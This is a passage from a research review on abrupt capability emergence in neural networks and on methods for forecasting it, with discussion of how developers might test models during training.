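U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where *B* is now the batch size and *C* the number of tokens in each text. With texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer steps but about nine times as many tokens.

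Copying ability jumps during training. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, so if every model trained on the same data in the same batches, a plot of copying ability against size should show no jump within that range.

Batch sizes between 4 and 512 had no consistent effect on the slope of the rise. Smaller batches mean more gradient noise, so this suggests that noise shifts when the rise happens without making it more gradual. The test is fairly rough, because batch size also changes how much text the model sees per step, and the models were saved at widely spaced points in training. Aoyama and colleagues also located the start of each rise by fitting straight segments to the curve, a method that finds a corner even in smooth curves.

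Raising the share of texts with repeated word pairs made the rise steeper but did not clearly change when it began. This seems to conflict with the results of Zucchet and colleagues, but Aoyama and colleagues tested so few settings that they could have missed a moderate shift. Their models also formed induction heads earlier when texts were longer, whereas longer sequences delayed the jump in the recall task. They suggest that longer natural texts supply more tokens per step and more repetition, and that this outweighs the greater difficulty of the search.

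Aoyama and colleagues also examined the final state, in 60 models trained on artificial text with controlled repetition. They varied how often a token recurs within a text and how reliably the same token follows it again. Induction heads formed only above a boundary:

reliability ≈ 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens are recurrences, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time. At 1%, the figure is about 89%. This threshold is in the data rather than in training time, but the fitted curve is not very sharp. At a fixed frequency, the head score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as reliability increases by a factor of about 2.3. All 60 models were the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether the boundary would sharpen in larger ones.

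Some real training texts help language models learn to copy far more than others. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated each text's contribution to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these were computer code or markup with highly repetitive patterns. Removing the most influential texts made the heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

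The influential texts were spread evenly over training, so no special batch triggered the jump. When Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts, the head scores still rose. The models with removed or repeated texts also eventually reached similar scores. So uneven data mostly changed when the jump happened in these experiments. A stronger intervention can apparently prevent it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes work by Wang and Murfet in which giving tokens different weights sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model.

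### Learning the grammar of an artificial language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) asked why several abilities sometimes appear together. They trained a transformer on sentences from an artificial language with a fixed grammar and type constraints, which are rules about meaning. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language had 900 entities (people and things) and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes.

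The model had to produce valid sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences from given words. Lubana and colleagues used two order parameters, the share of generated sentences that follow the grammar and the share that pass the type checks. They averaged over three seeds. Because they trained on new sentences at every step, their claims concern training time and the amount of data together.

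The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, its score on which subjects, verbs and objects can go together rose suddenly from almost zero to almost perfect. Scores for unscrambling and for building sentences jumped shortly afterwards. Partial-credit scores rose too, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the jumps. The loss on each task also dropped, but the drop looked smoother in the total loss.

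The tasks all require the grammar and the type constraints, so scores on many of them can jump together when the model learns these, even if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If the model has already learned everything else that half the tasks require, the average score jumps from zero to 50% at that point, and the model learns the other half gradually afterwards. Differences between tasks therefore make the jump smaller but leave it just as sharp.

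The same experiment also shows gradual learning of descriptive constraints, the rules for which adjectives suit which entity. Learning these requires information about thousands of separate properties. The score for them stayed just above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until about step 10,000. It then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, to 30–35%. The curve's slope changed abruptly at the start of this rise, but the score did not jump.

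### Where percolation puts the threshold

Lubana and colleagues explain the corner with percolation, the theory of when scattered links join into one large network. They treat each entity and each property as a point, and link an entity to a property whenever a training sentence combines them. If the model has seen that a man walks, that a lawyer walks and that a man is tall, it could infer that a lawyer can be tall, because a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "tall".

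Suppose that the data contain a share *p* of the possible links between *E* entities and *K* properties. An entity then has about *pK* properties, and each of these leads to about *pE* other entities. The chain keeps growing if the product exceeds 1, so the threshold is

p_c ≈ 1/√(EK)

This resembles the avalanche condition in the random-field magnet, where each flip must trigger at least one more. A class here has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs would be enough to form a large cluster. The pairs that appear are random, but in large networks the threshold is nearly the same for every sample. The transition is continuous, and the size of the largest cluster grows from zero in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

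The theoretical model predicts that with four times as many properties, the corner should appear after only twice as much training, whereas memorising every pair would take about four times as much. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and divided training time by its square root, the corners in the type-check curves lined up. The predicted scaling therefore agrees well with the results, but the predicted threshold agrees less well. The threshold for all ten classes together is only about 4,000 different pairs, and the language model had probably seen far more than that by step 10,000.

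Percolation also fails to explain the unscrambling task. Its starting point scaled as the number of properties to the power 1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when the number of entities doubled. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this. Their comparison shows where the corner lies but not whether it becomes sharper as the language grows.

### A small model learning Shakespeare

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025) looks for a transition in a more ordinary setting. Hong and Hong trained one kind of model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and 600 epochs. They placed the change at epochs 230 to 250. Around that time, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of wrong words peaked and then collapsed, but the loss curves stayed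 smooth.

To calculate their main order parameter, they cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of this count by its mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, and they interpret a lower value as a sign of structure. During training, the ratio for correct words fell below 1 while the ratio for wrong words rose towards 1.

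A fixed window produces this exchange without any structure. If each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for wrong ones:

| Share of correct words | Ratio for correct words | Ratio for wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The exchange may therefore reflect little more than the model writing more correct words. The second measure, the distance of the whole distribution from a Poisson distribution, would increase for the same reason, so the two measures are not independent evidence.

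Hong and Hong also interpret the temporary rise in wrong words as the crossing of a barrier, as at a first-order transition. But crossing a barrier in the training loss would make the loss rise temporarily, and they report that the loss stayed smooth. They used only one model size, so their experiment cannot distinguish a transition from a crossover. They leave the comparison of sizes to future work.

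### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

A large model could grok piece by piece if different parts of the training data switch at different times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for this in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They used ten copies of the model saved during one training run and studied mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

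They report "local grokking" rather than grokking of the whole dataset at once. The loss on a group of training texts levels off, and accuracy on related test questions jumps later. The groups switched at different times, with longer delays for those the model memorised later. In the terms used for magnets, this spread in switching times would be smearing. The claim concerns time, and the loss changes much more smoothly than the accuracy.

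However, the leaps largely result from how Li and colleagues grouped the questions. They put questions together if the model answered them correctly from the same saved copy onwards. The model must have answered every question in a group wrongly at the copy just before, or the question would belong to an earlier group, so accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% even if the model is guessing. The delays are more informative because the grouping alone does not fix their length, but Li and colleagues concentrated on texts memorised early, which leaves more room for long delays.

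They also tracked the subnetworks that the model used for each text. After the loss on a text had settled, the text's route through the layers became more regular and more like the routes of similar texts. These measures correlated with test accuracy at about 0.92 or more in absolute value. But each correlation was calculated from fewer than ten copies of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Still, the finding suggests that the model keeps reorganising, though gradually, after its loss has levelled off.

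*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) follows models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on five grammatical phenomena. It groups test sentences by whether their key phrases appeared directly in the training text. This grouping avoids the built-in leap because it doesn't depend on the model's answers, so a late and sudden rise in performance on the unexposed sentences would be a real finding about the model.

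## What does this mean for predicting sudden gains in ability?

Developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they finish training it, and preferably before they start. How early they can predict this depends partly on how randomness has affected the transition in the model's learned representations.

Developers get the most warning when a transition is smeared. Parts of the ability appear separately, so a model that cannot yet do the whole task already succeeds on some versions of it, and developers can count these successes and extrapolate. A rounded transition may give less warning, because the whole rise can fall within a narrow range of model sizes or training steps. But the rise is continuous, so developers who measure often enough can track it.

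A jump with hysteresis is harder to forecast. The new state can be the best one long before training reaches it, so one model's lack of an ability is weak evidence that the next run will lack it too. The jump also may not reverse when the training conditions do. In the three-layer network with a weight penalty, a learned feature survived past the point where the best state changed. If a developer discovers an unwanted ability and goes back to the old training settings, the model might keep it.

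When runs' scores fall into two clusters, a single predicted score is misleading because the average may be a score that no run would get. A useful forecast gives both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that do not require a detailed model of the system. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as its current state loses stability.

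Landau's formula for the magnet shows why this happens. With no field and positive *r*, the free energy near *m* = 0 is about *rm*², so the force pulling a disturbance back is 2*rm*. The disturbance therefore fades over a time of about 1/(2*r*), and when *r* falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery takes 100 times as long. Random fluctuations in *m* also grow because the force is weaker. An observer can measure either effect without knowing *r*.

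However, the transition at *r* = 0 is continuous. *Predicting catastrophic shifts* (Weissmann and Shnerb, 2015) points out that recovery in ecosystems also slows before smooth, reversible declines, so slowing alone does not show that a catastrophe is coming.

Jumps can also come without much slowing. Take the magnet with two wells from the start of the report (*r* = −2, *u* = 1), which begins in the left-hand well while the field *h* rises:

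| Field *h* | Barrier out of the left-hand well | Recovery time, relative to *h* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.004 | 7.3 |
| 1.54 | 0 | infinite |

Without noise, recovery slows greatly before the magnet jumps. If noise can carry the magnet over a barrier of 0.55, it jumps at about *h* = 0.5, when recovery takes only about 25% longer than at the beginning. An observer would probably not notice such a small change.

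Weissmann and Shnerb expect this to be the usual case in real landscapes. Disturbances create patches of bare soil, and large patches start to spread once stress passes the Maxwell point, beyond which bare soil is more stable than vegetation. In their model the Maxwell point is at a stress of 222, below the 250 at which the vegetated state disappears. Both states are still stable at 222, and there is no critical slowing down.

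They suggest watching patches of vegetation instead. In their simulations of an abrupt collapse, large patches tended to grow and small ones to shrink, and the minimum size a patch needed to grow increased as the collapse approached. Before a gradual decline, small patches did better than large ones. The method therefore distinguishes the two kinds of transition, but it relies on neighbouring sites, which a densely connected layer does not have.

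A related warning sign may suit abilities that depend on links between facts, as in the percolation account of Lubana and colleagues. In *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026) pick random points in a network of linked points as "observers" and count how many others connect to them. The number of connected points gained per added observer rises strongly as the number of links approaches the threshold where one giant cluster forms. In the simplest random network, the average cluster contains 2 points at half the threshold and 10 points at 90% of it. Researchers could calculate this for the facts in a training set before training a model, although the percolation threshold did not match the learning curves of Lubana and colleagues very well.

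Goltsev and Dorogovtsev also found that the susceptibility of a *k*-core rises before one kind of jump, the core's collapse. A *k*-core is a group of points that each have at least *k* neighbours within the group, and it collapses abruptly when too many points disappear. Since the measure requires an existing core, it can be used to predict the core's loss but not its formation.

### A trial on neural networks

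Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tested an indicator of lost stability on neural networks. It uses a network's internal representations and needs no correct answers. Yang fits a set of clusters to the representations without affecting training. The indicator compares the clusters' precision *β*, which is higher for tighter clusters, with a critical value

β_c = 1/λ_max

where *λ_max* is the largest variance of the representations in any direction. When *β* exceeds *β_c*, a description in which all the clusters coincide becomes unstable, and the clusters can separate.

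In a small transformer learning addition on a 97-hour clock, *β* passed *β_c* at about step 37, but the network didn't generalise until about step 8,900. Yang concludes that the network became eligible to generalise almost immediately, then took thousands of steps to leave an unstable state.

The crossing is not very useful for forecasting generalisation. It came between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs of the main experiment, but the delay before generalisation depended heavily on the settings. Networks trained on half of the pairs generalised after about 1,250 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 1, the delay was about 147,000 steps. The crossing also occurred in three runs without weight decay that did not generalise within 50,000 steps, though they might have done so with longer training. To predict the timing, Yang uses a power law fitted to six strengths of weight decay, in which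 the delay is proportional to the strength to the power −1.23.

Yang then tested whether the indicator could warn of faulty training. Yang trained an image network without labels for 50 epochs, once normally and once under each of four altered conditions. When Yang removed a step that keeps the network's outputs distinct, the indicator departed from the normal run at epoch 2, eight epochs before the quality of the network's image clusters did, which would be a useful warning. But the indicator did not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. In a run with small batches, it also departed at epoch 2, yet that run ended with a cluster accuracy of about 70%, compared with 55% for the normal run.

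The experiment also used only one seed per condition, so it cannot rule out that two normal runs might differ by as much as the alarm threshold. Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results and says that quoting the lead times as detection times would require more seeds.

### Forecasts from smaller models

The most direct way to predict what a larger model will do is to find traces of the ability in smaller ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) revealed such traces by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A model that only guesses when given a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models can do better than chance.

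They described the score on a task as

score = A max(E − L, 0) + B

where *L* is the model's loss on ordinary text. The score stays at the floor *B* until the loss falls below *E*, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line. With *D* fine-tuning examples, they found that

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

The method fits *k*, *α* and *C* to small models, then extrapolates to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Snell and colleagues made forecasts from saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested four abilities that the larger models were known to have, and counted a forecast as successful if it placed *E* within 0.1 of the true loss.

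With all the small-model data, the forecasts succeeded on all four tasks. Removing the most capable copies then tested how early the method works. It could still forecast emergence at 4.3 times the compute of the best remaining copy for MMLU, 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common sense. The mathematics figure slightly overstates the method's reach, because one forecast that used more capable copies failed.

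An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast when LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.16%. They put the threshold at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the predicted size by a factor of two or three. Nobody could check the forecast because the family has no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

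The method's false alarm rate also has not been measured, since all four test abilities did emerge. The method also assumes that the curve has a sharp corner. It fits a flat line followed by a rising one, which will produce a value of *E* even if the real curve bends smoothly.

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly fail a test that allows one attempt. PassUntil, a method from 2024, keeps sampling answers until one passes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil's resolution as effectively infinite and reports that the method makes the chance of solving a problem predictable from small models. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 100,000 attempts to get ten successes, which are enough to estimate the chance to within about 30%.

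This should work well when a score looks abrupt only because every part of a long answer has to be right. It cannot help much if the chance of success stays flat and then jumps, or if a computer cannot check the answers.

Averages over problems can also hide the cases that matter most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a rare behaviour across larger sets of prompts. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some set sizes. At each model's worst set size, it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. Among the Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 246 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These results cover one behaviour score and one collection of prompts, so other behaviours may be more predictable.

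Loss can be forecast further ahead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also describes work that predicts the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, for models trained with up to about 20 times the compute of those used for fitting. But if an ability appears below a certain loss, we can use such a forecast to predict when a model will gain the ability only if we already know that threshold.

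*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) predicts how much later a skill appears when the training data contain fewer examples of it. It fits this relation on smaller models and tests it on 7-billion-parameter models with three seeds. In one test, the training data contained only 5% of the usual examples of grammatical agreement. The method could help a developer choose training data. However, each prediction starts from the learning curve of an equally large model that received all the examples, so the method does not predict when a skill will first appear at a new model size.

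### Forecasts during a single run

A developer can also watch for the parts of a mechanism to form during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests this on induction heads, which need a previous-token head to work. In it, 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed learned an artificial language. The forecast was an alarm that went off when the previous-token head's score passed 0.10.

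The models began to copy repeated patterns between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the time to emergence, and it ranked the runs almost perfectly by when copying began (a correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe calibrated the forecast on 15 of the runs and predicted a 300-step window for each of the other 15. Copying began within the predicted window in all 15.

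This clearly improves on predicting the same date for every run, although that prediction would have been off by at most about 900 steps. Fifteen successes out of 15 are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%.

Howe also measured false alarms, which few forecasting studies do. The alarm never went off in 15 further runs where induction heads could not form, either because the text never repeated itself or because the model had only one layer. Howe then built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. The previous-token head formed whether or not induction was possible, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time, and the alarm then gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

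The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold under all settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came about 84% of the way to emergence, and Howe turned this into a rule that emergence follows at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule held in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise than the original forecast. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts emergence between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a window nearly as wide as the whole spread between the original seeds.

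Howe's experiments on grokking are less encouraging. An alarm that combined several measures gave 10,400 steps' notice of generalisation on new seeds, but it failed when the training method changed, because the measures that prevented false alarms no longer meant the same thing. Another measure, which, like Yang's indicator, didn't require knowing the correct answers, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but a planned second test showed that it responded largely to Howe's changes in the training method rather than to the coming generalisation.

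Predicting sudden gains this way depends on knowing what to watch. Induction heads have a known precursor, but most abilities that developers worry about do not. Howe adds that leading developers have only one run of each large model and no comparison runs in which the ability cannot appear.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), the general-purpose forecasters GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were no better overall at predicting individual runs than a rule that repeats the last observed value. On flat stretches, they forecast gains that did not occur. More context did not help, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 27%.

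### Why a steady index can hide abrupt changes

Total scores across many tests are easier to forecast. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article on that finding, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend.

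An index can rise steadily even if every ability it covers appears abruptly. Suppose an index averages 200 abilities, each of which jumps from 0 to 100 in a single day, and about four jump each month at independent times. The index then rises by about two points a month, give or take one, and by about 24 points a year, give or take three or four. A forecaster could predict the index quite well without knowing which abilities come next. If 100 abilities remain, any particular one has about a 4% chance of appearing next month. The same averaging makes a network's loss fall smoothly when it learns many skills, each suddenly but at different times.

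If 40 of the 200 abilities appeared together, the index would jump by 20 points. Its steady rise is therefore evidence against many of the abilities Google measures improving sharply at once, but one of them, or an ability the index leaves out, could still have improved suddenly.

Scores on an index can also appear to jump because models come out rarely. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the new model scores 53 on the firm's own index, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash series, released more than seven months earlier. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 41, so including it splits the rise into steps of 11 and 12 points. More frequent releases, or tests of copies saved during training, might have shown a gradual climb.

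### Should developers expect surprises?

The main reason to expect sudden gains is that some abilities depend on one mechanism or one missing part. Theory and small experiments both indicate that a network can learn a single feature very suddenly, after a long period of little change in its outputs. If many skills need the same part, they can appear together. The random seed can also determine whether a particular run succeeds. Even smooth progress can have abrupt consequences, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for policy, as Snell and colleagues point out.

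One reason to expect gradual change is that broad abilities draw on many skills, which networks learn at different times because the skills differ in frequency and difficulty. Features that share dimensions also mostly compete, which spreads changes out instead of letting one change trigger others. Many published jumps in ability become smooth when measured with a finer score.

Sudden gains seem more likely in narrow abilities with a single bottleneck than in broad ones such as writing or general programming. Dangerous abilities are harder to classify. Planning a cyberattack takes many skills, but a model that has all except one could gain the ability suddenly when it learns the last.

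If change is gradual, testing each new model on a fixed set of tasks is probably enough, as long as compute does not increase too much between models. The method of Snell and colleagues predicted abilities across about a two- to fourfold increase in compute. A developer relying on it would have to repeat the forecast roughly every time compute doubles, because a tenfold increase would leave much of the range uncovered.

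If surprises are likely, developers also need to test during training. In Howe's case, the change came about 19% more steps into training than the alarm. Saving four copies of the model per doubling of training spaces them 19% apart, which is barely close enough for one to fall between the alarm and the change. Saving eight per doubling would usually put two there, and would produce about 106 copies between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Running every test on each copy would be expensive, but a developer could run a few cheap internal measures on all of them and start the full tests when one of those measures changes.

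Training with several random seeds is more useful for forecasting than for checking a finished model, which a developer has to test directly. Predicting whether the next run will succeed requires an estimate of the chance of success, and getting that estimate to within about 10 percentage points can take 25 runs. Getting it to within 5 points can take 100. If each small run used one-hundredth of the large model's compute, 25 of them would use a quarter of it. The small runs would help only if the chance of success changes predictably with model size, which is uncertain.

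A model that fails a test may still be close to passing it. Snell and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also test fine-tuned copies, particularly if users will be able to fine-tune the model. A pass or fail early in training can also change later. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training, with the score of its best head falling from 0.93 to 0.36.
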